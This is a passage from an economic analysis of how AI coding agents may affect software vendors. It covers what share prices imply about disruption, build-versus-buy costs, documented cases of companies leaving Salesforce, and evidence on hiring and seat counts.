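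The implied chance of disruption also depends on how likely the complementarity case is. If that case has a 25 percent chance, a price of $54.9 billion implies a 50 percent chance of disruption and a 25 percent chance of the base case. An investor who thinks AI will either ruin or enrich the company can therefore agree on the price with one who thinks it will probably do neither.

Investors who try to separate winners from losers use the same arithmetic with a different probability for each company. Suppose a sector's companies are equally valuable, but half have a 10 percent chance of disruption and the other half a 74 percent chance. Shares in the safer half fall by 6 percent and the rest by 46 percent, for an average of 26 percent. The average would be the same if every company had a 42 percent chance, but investors can tell the two cases apart by the gaps between individual share prices.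 The wide gap between infrastructure and application companies in Evercore's July figures fits the first case better.

The example also explains why a share can drop so far in one day. In the first three years, shareholders cannot tell from good results which case they are in. If the probability stays at 42 percent, the company is worth about $61 billion at the end of year three. Once shareholders begin to find out in year four, the value goes to either $87 billion or $25 billion. Actual news is less decisive, but when a vendor reports slower growth in new contracts, as ServiceNow did in October, investors get an early look at later years, so a small change in contracts can move the price a lot.

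### The discount rate can have the same effect

If the required return rises from 10 to 11 percent and the base-case cash flows stay the same, the company's value falls 14 percent, to $63.8 billion. At a required return slightly above 12 percent, the loss reaches 26 percent, the same as with a 42 percent chance of disruption. Inferring a forecast about AI from a fall in price therefore requires some evidence about whether the required return or the expected chance of disruption has changed.

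AI could itself raise the return investors require. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) presents an economic model of the AI boom in which the interest rate on safe assets rises by about half a percentage point. The equity premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe assets, rises by about three points. If both increases applied in full to the invented company, its discount rate would rise to 13.5 percent and its value would fall by 37 percent to $46.9 billion, even with no loss of customers. However, the economy in the model also grows unusually fast, by an expected 7 percent a year in the long run. A valuation that includes the higher discount rate but not the faster growth will be too low.

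A general rise in discount rates hurts growing companies most, but it hurts other companies too. When the rate goes from 10 to 11 percent, a company whose cash flow never grows loses 9 percent of its value, compared with 14 percent for the growing one. In early February 2026, the S&P 500 was flat for the year while software shares had fallen by more than a fifth. Higher discount rates across the market can't explain much of that difference. They are a more plausible explanation for the fall in November, when traders had come to expect an increase in interest rates and nearly everything fell.

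Investors may also demand a higher return specifically from software shares because these companies' futures have become harder to predict. In standard finance theory, a risk justifies a higher return only if investors can't diversify it away, and those who also own companies that gain from AI have diversified away part of this one. Raising the discount rate can also count the same risk twice. An analyst who gives disruption a 42 percent chance and then adds two percentage points to the rate "for AI risk" will value the company at $42.7 billion instead of $54.9 billion.

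### Working backward from the price

In a reverse valuation, the analyst starts with the market price and solves for the growth that would justify it. The analyst first fixes a discount rate and the shape of the forecast, such as ten years of steady growth followed by 3 percent growth thereafter. For the invented company at a price of $54.9 billion, the implied growth rate is about 6 percent a year for ten years, compared with 10 percent in the base case.

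The method is useful because it replaces a vague question, whether a share is cheap, with one that an investor can research. Someone who knows the company's customers may have a good idea of whether 6 percent growth is likely. A fall of 26 percent can also reflect an ordinary slowdown, since plenty of companies slow from 10 to 6 percent growth without any effect from AI, because they run out of new customers.

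Software shares have crashed for ordinary reasons before. Tunguz (2026) recalls February 5, 2016, when LinkedIn fell 43 percent after forecasting growth of 20 to 22 percent, while analysts had expected 30 percent. Salesforce lost 13 percent the same day. The 2016 selloff reversed within weeks. In the 2026 selloff, according to Tunguz, shares of companies growing faster than 20 percent a year were up and shares of slower-growing companies were down. This pattern is consistent with the AI explanation, since investors may think that agents threaten mature products most, but it would look much the same if investors had only lost patience with slow growth.

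The answer also depends on whether the analyst subtracts stock pay from cash flow. At the end of July 2025, Salesforce's publicly held shares were worth about $192 billion, and its free cash flow for that fiscal year turned out to be $14.4 billion. With a 10 percent discount rate and 3 percent growth after year ten, cash flow would have to grow only about 2 percent a year for ten years to justify that value. But Salesforce also paid its staff $3.5 billion in shares. Subtracting that amount lowers cash flow to $10.9 billion and raises the required growth to about 6 percent. Both growth rates are too low, because the $192 billion leaves out shares held by executives and large shareholders.

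A single growth rate can also hide disagreement among investors. If half of them expect the company to grow by 10 percent a year and the others expect it to shrink, the price will settle somewhere in between. An analyst might then conclude from the price that "the market expects 6 percent" growth for ten years, even though no investor expects that.

### What the April multiples implied

Accounts of the April low mostly quoted multiples of expected earnings. According to Wallstreetcn's *Software Stocks Plunge, Yet Wall Street Dismisses Fears* (2026), the S&P index of North American software companies traded at 21 times expected earnings in mid-April, down from 40 the previous July and below its ten-year average of 34.

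Each of these multiples implies a growth rate if we assume the same pattern as for the invented company, with ten years of steady growth followed by 3 percent a year. The results are rough because they treat earnings as cash, and software companies often leave stock-based pay out of their reported earnings.

| Multiple of expected earnings | Growth for ten years, at a 10% discount rate | Growth for ten years, at an 8% discount rate |
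| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 (July 2025) | about 19% a year | about 13% a year |
| 34 (ten-year average) | about 16% a year | about 11% a year |
| 21 (mid-April 2026) | about 9% a year | about 4% a year |

Even at the low, the price of the average software company did not imply a shrinking business. In the disruption case, the hypothetical company would be worth only 8.5 times its expected cash flow. In July 2025, investors who wanted a return of 10 percent a year needed earnings to grow by 19 percent annually for a decade. Some of the fall may therefore have been a correction, triggered by AI, of prices that were already too high.

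The two columns also show that these estimates are imprecise, because they depend heavily on the discount rate. At a rate of 8 percent, the April price implies a severe slowdown to 4 percent growth, while at 10 percent the same price implies healthy growth of 9 percent.

SaaStr, a website for founders and managers of software companies, called the April prices a historic break because software shares had become cheaper than the S&P 500 relative to expected earnings. It put application software at 22.7 times expected earnings, down from 84 in 2021. The comparison with 2021 exaggerates how alarming the fall was. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a multiple of 84 requires growth of about 30 percent a year for ten years. Near-zero interest rates justified a lower discount rate in 2021, but few companies could have sustained anything close to that growth. The comparison with the S&P 500 is more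 informative. Investors had long paid extra for software companies because they expected them to outgrow the rest of the market, but had stopped doing so by April.

### What share prices may reveal about programmers' productivity

In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the narrower question of how much AI will raise the productivity of software engineering. According to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, the method uses how strongly companies' share returns move with an index of AI shares to estimate the productivity gain that investors expect.

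A simple example shows how share prices could contain information about the savings investors expect from AI. Two banks are alike except that one spends $2 billion a year on software engineers and the other $1 billion. After good news about AI, the first bank's market value rises by $2 billion more than the second's. If investors value both banks at ten times yearly profit, they must expect the first to gain an extra $200 million a year in profit. The first bank spends $1 billion more on engineers, so investors apparently expect AI to save 20 percent of engineering costs.

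Software vendors are the hardest companies to treat this way, even though they employ so many engineers. A bank can keep most of what it saves on programming because its customers come for loans. A software vendor sells programs, and the same tools lower costs for its competitors and for customers who might build their own, so its shares could fall on news of a huge productivity gain. Any estimate based on share prices therefore has to separate the savings on engineers from the effect of added competition. Shares in AI companies also move for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as the tighter credit that hurt chipmakers in the autumn of 2026.

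Borri and colleagues encountered the problem of discount rates in their own data. They measured weekly growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026 with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They sorted companies into five groups by how closely their shares had followed that growth. The group that had followed it most closely later earned 0.6 percent a week more than the group at the other end, which would compound to about 37 percent a year.

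The gap in returns may exist because investors see companies exposed to AI as riskier and require a higher return from them, or because investors kept learning during those two years which companies' cash flows AI would raise or displace. Borri and colleagues consider the returns consistent with both explanations. The second is plausible because a gap of 37 percent a year would be a very large reward for risk alone. If it is right, the gap should narrow as expectations settle. OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use and serves many developers, so its growth may be a poor guide to AI use in ordinary offices.

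### How quickly displacement reaches profits

The disruption case assumes that software companies will go three years without being affected, and the valuation depends heavily on whether that is realistic. *Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence from earlier technologies. It studies how US public companies fared between 1997 and 2019 when the technologies they relied on were similar to other companies' inventions.

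A language model summarized companies' patents and the descriptions of technology in their annual reports. Software then converted the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. A company was rated highly exposed if other companies' recent patents closely resembled its products and methods, and valuable patents carried more weight.

In the model behind the measure, inventions hurt a company in two ways. Advances in the methods a company uses raise demand for the specialists who know them, and so raise its wage bill. Better products from competitors also draw customers away. For small changes and a fixed amount of spending in the market, the second effect is:

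**percentage change in profit ≈ −(θ − 1) × competitors' market share × percentage improvement in their products**

Here θ measures how readily customers switch when a competitor offers better value. Suppose competitors with 30 percent of the market improve their products by 10 percent. If θ is 3, the company's profit falls by 6 percent. If θ is 1.5, because switching is difficult, it falls by only 1.5 percent. The claim that payroll software is safer than a project tracker assumes that payroll software has a lower θ, but θ is very hard to measure for AI agents.

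Kakhbod and colleagues found that companies with displacement one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, had profit growth about 11 percent lower after one year and 29 percent lower after five. Their revenue, market share and employment also fell, and these declines grew over time. Industries with more displacement did not become more productive on average, but the gap between their fastest- and slowest-growing companies widened. That wider gap is consistent with the view of investors who expect AI to sort software companies into winners and losers.

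Suppose the same figures apply to the invented company. Its cash flow is 11 percent below the base case in year one, and the gap widens steadily to 29 percent by year five and stays there. The company is then worth $54.0 billion, 27 percent less than in the base case. So an ordinary degree of displacement could justify a price fall as large as April's without cash flow shrinking forever. But the damage would be visible in the first year, when cash flow would be $2.94 billion, slightly less than the year before, instead of $3.30 billion.

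Software companies' results in 2026 did not follow that pattern, and analysts raised their earnings forecasts for the sector. Pessimists can answer that long contracts make software companies slower to react than the average company in the study. They can also point out that the measure counts patents granted over the previous five years, so many of the inventions were no longer new by the study's first year. Capable office agents had existed for less than a year at the time of the 2026 results.

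The study may not cover this kind of shock at all, because it leaves out unpatented inventions and those of companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. Much of what AI laboratories have produced falls into these categories. The study also measures a correlation, and companies exposed to new inventions may have been losing ground for other reasons. Its results still weaken the claim, convenient for pessimists, that several years of good earnings are no evidence against disruption. In the past, displaced companies usually began to suffer within a year, so each further year of healthy profits should lower an investor's estimate of the probability of disruption, though long contracts mean it should fall only a little at first.

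## Will customers build their own software?

Coding agents let companies write programs they used to rent, so a software vendor can lose business to its own customers as well as to rivals. Most documented replacements so far involve small tools or small companies, and in 2025 US software spending was still shifting toward packaged products. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) propose a cost test for whether to build or buy, and compare what customers could build with what they still buy.

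### What it costs to build and to buy

A customer rarely needs everything in a product. A department that pays for a screen recorder may only capture, trim and share clips, so a homemade tool that does those jobs well would be enough. Malo and colleagues therefore compare costs for one task at one customer over a fixed period. Building is cheaper when:

**implementation + verification + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failure < price + integration + administration + lock-in**

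Verification means checking that the program works as intended, and migration means moving data and users to it. The expected cost of failure is the probability of a breakdown multiplied by the damage it would cause. Integration means connecting the vendor's product to the customer's other programs. Lock-in covers losses that arise because leaving the vendor is hard, such as having to accept a price increase. Malo and colleagues also allow for convenience, control and trust, which are hard to price and can favor either building or buying.

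In this invented example, a company with 100 employees rents a project tracker at $35 per person per month, or $210,000 over five years. Integration adds $20,000, administration $50,000 and lock-in $20,000, for a total of $300,000. Suppose coding agents then cut the cost of implementing a replacement by 90 percent and leave every other cost unchanged.

| Cost over five years | Before coding agents | With coding agents |
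| --- | --- | --- |
| Implementation | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Verification | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Migration | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Hosting | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Maintenance | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected cost of failure | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total to build** | **$470,000** | **$335,000** |
| **Total to buy** | **$300,000** | **$300,000** |

The total cost of building falls by only 29 percent, and buying is still $35,000 cheaper. Maintenance, at $50,000 a year, now makes up three quarters of the cost of building. If agents also cut maintenance by a fifth, building becomes $15,000 cheaper than buying, but the vendor could then keep the customer with a discount of about 7 percent.

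The number of users also matters, because each extra user adds $2,100 to the cost of a subscription over five years but may add very little to the cost of an in-house program. If other costs stay the same, building becomes cheaper than subscribing at about 181 users without agents and about 117 with them.

The table's expected cost of failure assumes a 10 percent chance of a $200,000 loss. If a payroll program had the same chance of a $2 million loss, building it would cost $180,000 more, and buying at the same price would be cheaper than building even if agents wrote the code for free.

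Maintenance also makes up 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost, according to an old rule of thumb that Klotz (2026) applies to AI in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*. If that is right, free development would lower the lifetime cost by only 20 to 40 percent. But the rule comes from books published between 1980 and 2002, and agents can now do some maintenance, such as finding and fixing bugs. Klotz expects them to lower maintenance costs moderately, because people still have to check security and decide how the program should change.

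### What coding agents can build

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Malo and colleagues calculate that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95 percent interval: 102 to 154 days), a sevenfold increase each year. GPT-4 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes, while a model released in April 2026 reached 17.4 hours, above the 16 hours METR can measure reliably.

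If the trend continues, agents will reach week-long tasks around the end of 2026 and month-long tasks around September 2027. Extrapolations like this can easily go wrong, but an earlier one underestimated progress. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to models released in 2023 and 2024, and all eight later models exceeded its predictions, typically by a factor of 3.6.

A 50 percent success rate is too low for software that a business relies on. At an 80 percent success rate, the April model's limit drops to 3.1 hours, and the extrapolated date for month-long tasks moves to between September 2028 and August 2030. METR's tasks also end when the work is done, while a company has to keep its software running for years.

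The series stops in April 2026, but newer models do well on other tests. In Vibe Code Bench, models build a web application from a short description, and nine recent models scored between 86 and 92 percent on tests of the finished application's functions. An application that passes 90 percent of its tests may still be useless if it fails to save the customer's data. The testers also give each model a prepared environment, which removes some of the setup work a customer would face.

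The price of getting code written has fallen just as quickly. The cheapest run that solved at least 60 percent of the exercises in the Aider benchmark cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a drop of 97 percent. A 90 percent cut in implementation costs is therefore a plausible assumption for computing, but it is less certain for the hours employees spend explaining what they want and reviewing the result.

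The Craft suite is an example of how fast agents can now produce software. Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, the open-source project ArtCraft started 12 applications meant to replace programs such as Photoshop, Acrobat, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. The suite grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work, and at least 61 percent of the recorded changes credit an AI tool.

Its makers rate the applications a median of 50 percent ready for real work. Ratings range from 38 percent for the AutoCAD substitute to 62 percent for the Adobe Illustrator substitute. Reviewers complained of missing features and heavy memory use. The remaining half will probably take much longer than 12 days, since it includes the rarely used functions and unusual files that early testing misses.

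The suite is also a poor model of what a customer could do alone, because 876 people outside the project proposed changes to the code. An accounting department that wanted its own spreadsheet program couldn't count on that much help. It could, however, have an agent adapt an open-source program, which would be cheaper than building one from scratch.

Customers have more open-source alternatives to commercial software than before. Malo and colleagues picked 12 commercial products and found 575 open-source projects that may do the same main job. A third of these projects started after February 2025, when the first widely used coding agents came out. The true number of alternatives is probably lower, because the search relied partly on keywords. When they counted only projects that named the product they compete with and had some following, they found 45. All six candidates to replace Screen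 Studio, a screen recorder, were new, which fits the expectation that agents will threaten narrow tools first.

### More code without much more use

Writing code is only one stage of producing software, and the gains from AI shrink at the later stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and released versions by 30 percent.

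Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage needs both the output of the stage before it and human effort, and one can't easily replace the other. They estimated how closely the two are tied from the effects of autocomplete, an early kind of tool that only suggests code as the programmer types. With A as the factor by which the output of one stage grows, and human effort held constant, the output of the next stage grows by the factor:

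**(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code that developers changed by 3.28. From that, the formula predicts a 54 percent rise in the number of files changed, which is the next stage, and the measured rise was 51 percent. Even if the 3.28 multiplier grew without limit, the formula's predicted rise would be at most 59 percent. Further improvements to a tool that only writes code would therefore add little at the next stage.

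Coding agents have already exceeded that limit. Those that work alongside a programmer raised the number of files changed by 187 percent, probably because they also do some of the later-stage work. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code written and software released may narrow further as agents improve. They observed the bottleneck with the tools of 2022 to early 2026, and it may not hold for those of 2028.

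Finished programs also need users. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Android apps and Chrome extensions showed a similar pattern. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people can't find them among the others.

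This evidence is more of a problem for start-ups that hope to sell cheaply made software than for companies that build for themselves. Demirer and colleagues did not cover business software or internal tools. A tool that a department writes for its 40 employees needs no other users and will never appear in an app store. The department also knows its users and can tell them to switch.

### What companies report and what they spend

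The most direct evidence that agents already change buying decisions comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026. Of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 32 percent said their organization had skipped at least one software purchase because coding agents allowed it to make the product or feature itself (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

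The finding doesn't show how much money vendors lost. A company that skipped a $20 add-on counts the same as one that turned down a $1 million contract. Some respondents may also have counted products they would never have bought. McKinsey didn't check whether the homemade tools worked or were still in use a few months later.

EY (2026), another consulting firm, surveyed 534 senior US leaders in April and May. Among those whose organizations were investing in AI, 87 percent said they were testing or running programs to build their own software with AI. But 72 percent said problems with this software were slowing their progress, and they often named unapproved tools, compliance and security as obstacles. EY sells advice on AI, and 98 percent of the same group reported a positive return on their AI spending. These leaders may therefore have described their projects generously, which makes the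 problems they reported more believable.

Developers describe more modest projects. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 people described what they build in-house. The most common answers were small scripts (77.3 percent) and internal tools for their team (63.0 percent). Only 18.6 percent were replacing paid vendors.

The McKinsey and Stack Overflow figures are compatible. McKinsey asked about purchases that organizations had skipped, while Stack Overflow asked developers about the software they had built. A company can employ 50 developers who write scripts and only one who builds a replacement for a vendor's product. Malo and colleagues suggest repeating the developer question by 2028 to see whether the 18.6 percent figure has risen. People choose whether to answer the Stack Overflow survey, so an increase could partly reflect a change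 in who responds.

National spending figures show no shift toward companies building their own software. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of US business investment in software in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The rest, custom software from outside contractors, must have fallen from 39.7 to 37.1 percent. Packaged software therefore gained more share from contractors than from companies' own developers.

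The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles these figures, values in-house software by what companies pay their developers. If ten developers together earn $1.5 million a year and agents let them finish three times as many tools, the bureau still records $1.5 million. If the company then lays off three of them, the figure falls to $1.05 million, even though the other seven may produce more than all ten did before. Packaged software can also gain share because vendors raise prices. The series ends in 2025, the year coding agents came into wide use, so it rules out a large shift in spending up to that year but provides no evidence about 2026.

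More recent data come from Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Apple computers, some of whose users share their installation records. Installs of Postman, a commercial product for testing how programs exchange data, rose from about 63,000 in 2019 to 139,000 in 2026. Installs of Bruno, an open-source alternative, rose from almost none to about 76,000. Postman gained users despite Bruno's success, though Bruno may have taken some that Postman would otherwise have won. The comparison offers little evidence on coding agents in particular, because installs don't measure paid seats and Bruno is older than ChatGPT.

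Customers can leave quickly once a substitute is good enough. Questions posted on Stack Overflow fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026, as programmers found answers elsewhere. But the decline began years before ChatGPT, and users could leave easily because they paid no subscription and had no data they needed to move. A business that has kept its sales records in one program for ten years would find it much harder to switch.

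### Which software is most exposed

Klotz sorts business software into four groups based on how complex it is, how specific it is to one company, and how much regulation applies to it.

| Kind of software | Examples | Pressure to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commodity utilities | Internal tools, simple reports, basic workflows | High |
| Custom applications that set a company apart | Customer-facing features, its own analytics | High |
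| Regulated standard applications | Personnel systems in regulated industries, financial reporting, health records | Low |
| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, core accounting and planning systems | Very low |

Commodity utilities are exposed because agents write simple, familiar programs well and a failure does little damage. Custom applications are exposed because a vendor that sells the same product to many customers can't fit any of them perfectly, and agents have made a perfect fit affordable. A company may want a custom program even when a packaged one is cheaper.

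Customers are less likely to replace regulated software with their own, even when its functions are simple. Established vendors have spent years obtaining certifications and preparing the records that auditors ask for. Companies that sell AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code, so a bank that builds its own reporting program bears the whole loss if the program breaks a rule.

Systems of record have this problem and are also complex. A core accounting system exchanges data with dozens of other programs, and many of its rules exist only in employees' heads or in undocumented old code. An agent can't reproduce those rules unless someone tells it about them.

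Klotz expects companies to replace parts of large products more often than whole ones. A manufacturer might keep its vendor's accounting system but write its own purchasing screens and reports. The vendor would then keep the customer but sell it fewer add-ons.

A company also needs people who can direct agents and check their work. Without them, Klotz argues, building isn't realistic, however favorable the other costs are. A company that does build its own software depends on the supplier of its coding agent instead of a software vendor. That dependence is usually weaker, because the company owns the code and can have another supplier's agent work on it.

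Klotz derived these groups from economic theory and an assessment of what agents could do in early 2026, and has not tested them against actual decisions. The two low ratings are the most likely to become outdated, because they rest partly on weaknesses that agents may overcome. Liability and certification should change more slowly.

### Companies that have left a vendor

Customer relationship software doesn't fit neatly into one of Klotz's groups. An airline may use Salesforce to store millions of records and the rules for handling them, while a company with 24 employees may use it as little more than a shared contact list. Most of the customers that have left are more like the small company.

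Bratton's *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce* describes Greenleaf Management, a property company in Atlanta with about 55 employees. Greenleaf replaced Salesforce with an application it built using Claude Code and tools from the start-up Replit. The company reports saving around $100,000 a year, and the new application costs about $300 a month to maintain.

At least five companies with 20 to 70 employees dropped Salesforce or its competitor HubSpot within six months, according to 李 in *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*. Hank AI, a medical software company with 24 full-time employees, let a $40,000-a-year Salesforce contract lapse in January 2026 and expected its replacement to cost about $500 a year. Atonom, a start-up with 45 employees, gave up a contract of the same size and expected to pay $1,200.

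These savings look overstated because the running costs seem to leave out employees' time. If an engineer who costs $150,000 a year spent one day a week on the new program, that would add $30,000 a year, three quarters of what Hank AI used to pay Salesforce. The Seattle Seawolves, a professional rugby team, had four engineers build a replacement for Salesforce and a ticketing system in four months, and cut software spending by about $100,000. At the same cost per engineer, four months of full-time work by four engineers would cost $200,000. The project could still pay off within a few years, but much more slowly than the savings alone suggest.

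Losses of this size hardly affect a large vendor. Salesforce would have to lose about 10,000 contracts worth $40,000 a year each to lose 1 percent of its revenue. The small companies matter more as a possible early sign that larger customers will adopt the method.

Larger customers have more to move. Engine, a business travel company with about 1,000 employees, has used Salesforce for nearly ten years. One of its executives estimated that switching would take at least a year and said the company had no plans to leave. Bobby Mukherjee, who runs the IT consultancy Loka, said a few clients had cut their yearly software costs by 40 to 80 percent with their own AI tools. He still usually advises clients to keep their existing software and build on top of it, because building a replacement takes engineers away from work that sets the business apart. Kahn raised the same objection in February.

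Sanofi, a French drugmaker with about 75,000 employees, is the largest documented case of a company trying to do without much of a major vendor's product. It is reducing its use of ServiceNow and building agents with the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor to handle work such as reports of broken equipment. According to Fortune (2026), Sanofi's digital chief, Emmanuel Frenehard, wants agents to resolve as much as 80 percent of employees' IT requests without human help, which he said could save 10 million euros a year.

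Those are targets, and Frenehard has acknowledged considerable resistance from his own team. ServiceNow would not lose the full 10 million euros, because some of the savings would come from other software and from outsourcing firms. Sanofi runs the agents with software from the start-up Elementum AI and data stored with Snowflake, so part of the money it stops paying ServiceNow will go to other software vendors.

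People who expect AI to destroy software vendors often cite Klarna, a Swedish payments company, whose chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, announced that it had dropped Salesforce's customer software. Klarna replaced it with its own system, not a language model. Siemiatkowski told ITPro that the company built the system on Neo4j, a database product from another vendor, to bring together information scattered across many programs. He did not expect other companies to follow. Salesforce Ben, a website for Salesforce users, pointed out that Klarna also remained a Salesforce customer because it kept using Slack, the messaging program that Salesforce owns.

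Most large companies are more likely to change part of how they use their software than to cancel it. According to The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday*, AI is unlikely to completely replace programs that hold employee and financial records, but it could limit their growth. Some Workday customers have already begun to use AI agents alongside its software.

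## Will there be fewer seats, and can vendors charge for something else?

A customer that keeps its vendor can still buy fewer seats. Whether this hurts the vendor depends on how many people still use the software once agents do part of their work, and on whether the vendor can replace the lost revenue. The evidence on jobs so far points to slower hiring at some companies, which reduces seats much more gradually than layoffs would. The evidence on replacement revenue comes mostly from Salesforce, which reported fast-growing revenue from agents until it stopped publishing the figure in December.

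### What a vendor has to replace

Suppose a customer pays $1,200 a year for each of 1,000 seats, then cuts 20 percent of them. Its annual bill falls from $1.2 million to $960,000. To recover the difference from the remaining seats alone, the vendor would have to raise the price per seat by 25 percent, to $1,500.

The vendor could instead charge for the agents that now do some of the work. But $240,000 of agent revenue would not make up for $240,000 of lost seat revenue, because agents use more computing power. If seats earn a gross margin of 80 percent, the vendor has lost $192,000 of gross profit. At a 50 percent margin on agents, it needs twice that amount in new revenue:

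**240,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 384,000**

The customer then pays $1.344 million in total, 12 percent more than before, and the vendor earns the same gross profit. The result depends heavily on the margin.

| Gross margin on agents | Agent revenue needed | Change in the customer's total bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $240,000 | 0% |
| 70% | $274,000 | +3% |
| 50% | $384,000 | +12% |
| 40% | $480,000 | +20% |

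At a 50 percent margin, the customer pays $1,920 for each seat it dropped, which is little compared with the wages it saves if it also cut 200 jobs. It may still refuse to pay that much if another company offers the same agent for less. Revenue growth could mislead investors here, because the vendor could report 12 percent more revenue from this customer without making any more profit.

### Companies exposed to agents advertise fewer jobs

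The number of seats follows employment, so studies of hiring may give an early sign of whether seats will fall. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compared job advertisements at companies with different exposure to AI agents. Three of its four authors also wrote the study of share returns and AI use, and both papers use OpenRouter's records.

The economists first measured how much work agents were doing. They counted the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or search a database. These responses made up 8.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later.

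For each company, they then estimated how its shares had moved with the weekly growth in agent use over the previous 26 weeks, after allowing for the movement of the whole market:

**share return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return + error**

The exposure measure, β, is higher for companies whose shares tended to do better in weeks when agent use grew faster. It does not measure how many of a company's jobs an agent could do, but it seems to reflect something about agents. Companies with a β one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their filings over the next six months, when the average likelihood was 5.5 percent.

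The job data come from Lightcast, which collects postings from company websites and job boards. The sample has 34.8 million US postings from 1,784 listed companies between January 2022 and July 2026. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher than similar companies in the same industry had 2.11 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine. The average company posted 334 jobs a month, so the six-month effect is about seven fewer postings a month.

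A company's share price and hiring can both fall for reasons unrelated to agents, such as poor prospects. Borri and colleagues therefore ran a second test around September 29, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0. They fixed each company's exposure just before that date and followed its job postings afterward. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73 percent lower growth in postings over the next six months. Before the release, exposure and posting growth had no statistically significant relation.

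The second test is more persuasive, but it assumes that exposed and unexposed companies would have hired at the same pace without the release. Exposed companies might also have been reacting to something else that autumn. A β based on 26 weekly returns is also noisy, although random noise is more likely to hide an effect than create one.

Nearly all the decline was in less senior jobs. After the release, postings that asked for less than six years of experience grew 4.87 percent less at more exposed companies, while postings for experienced staff did not change significantly. Advertised wages did not fall.

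### Why fewer job postings are not yet fewer seats

Most hiring replaces people who leave. Take a company with 1,000 employees that loses 150 a year and normally hires 150. If its hiring falls by 2.11 percent, it hires about 147 people and ends the year with 997 employees. If every employee has a seat, the company needs 0.3 percent fewer seats. Even with the larger 4.73 percent effect, it needs only 0.7 percent fewer. At either rate, it would take decades to lose 20 percent of its seats.

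That calculation may understate the problem. Borri and colleagues measured a difference between companies, so their result would not include a decline that affected all companies equally. Job losses may also be concentrated in the departments that buy the most software. Sales and support teams, which are Salesforce's main users, hire many people with little experience.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Orderlies don't use sales software, so a hospital that hires fewer of them has no sales software seats to cancel. A company may post fewer jobs because fewer people quit, in which case its headcount doesn't change. Some employers use one advertisement to fill several openings.

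Payroll records are more relevant to software vendors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2026 that employment had grown more slowly among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because companies hired fewer of them. Hampole and colleagues found that AI reduces demand for the tasks it can do, but that much of the job loss is offset as companies adopting it grow and workers move to other tasks. Both findings are more consistent with gradual pressure on seat numbers than with the sudden cuts in Citrini's fictional memo.

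Vendors have also sold fewer seats than expected for reasons other than AI agents. In May 2024, before office agents could do much, Workday told investors that customers were committing to lower headcounts at renewal than it had expected. Workday's prices depend largely on the size of a customer's workforce, so it notices such changes early. A similar remark today would probably lead investors to sell software shares again, but they would need to rule out a hiring slowdown before blaming agents.

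### Most vendors do not publish seat counts

Microsoft is the main exception. In January 2026 it reported more than 450 million paid seats for the business versions of its office programs, up 6 percent in a year. Much of the growth came from small businesses and from frontline workers such as shop staff, whose seats are cheaper. Microsoft also had 15 million paid seats for its AI assistant Copilot, about 3 percent of the total. These figures predate almost all use of office agents by ordinary companies.

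Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday, Adobe and Atlassian don't regularly publish their number of paid seats. Salesforce has said that its sales, service and Slack products have more seats than a year ago, but not how many more. Investors have to infer the rest from retention and contract figures, which don't always show seat cuts. ServiceNow's renewal rate normally treats a customer as lost only if it leaves or cancels most of its contract, so a customer that renews 800 of 1,000 seats would not lower the rate.

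Net revenue retention would capture such a cut, but Salesforce doesn't publish it. The nearest figure it mentions is net new annual order value, the yearly value of new orders minus what it loses from existing customers. In its results for the quarter to July, Salesforce (2026) said this measure was growing at its fastest pace in four years. Because the measure subtracts losses, its growth is reasonable evidence that customers had not made large-scale seat cuts by the summer. But it combines seats with prices, upgrades and agents, so gains in those could have offset some lost seats.

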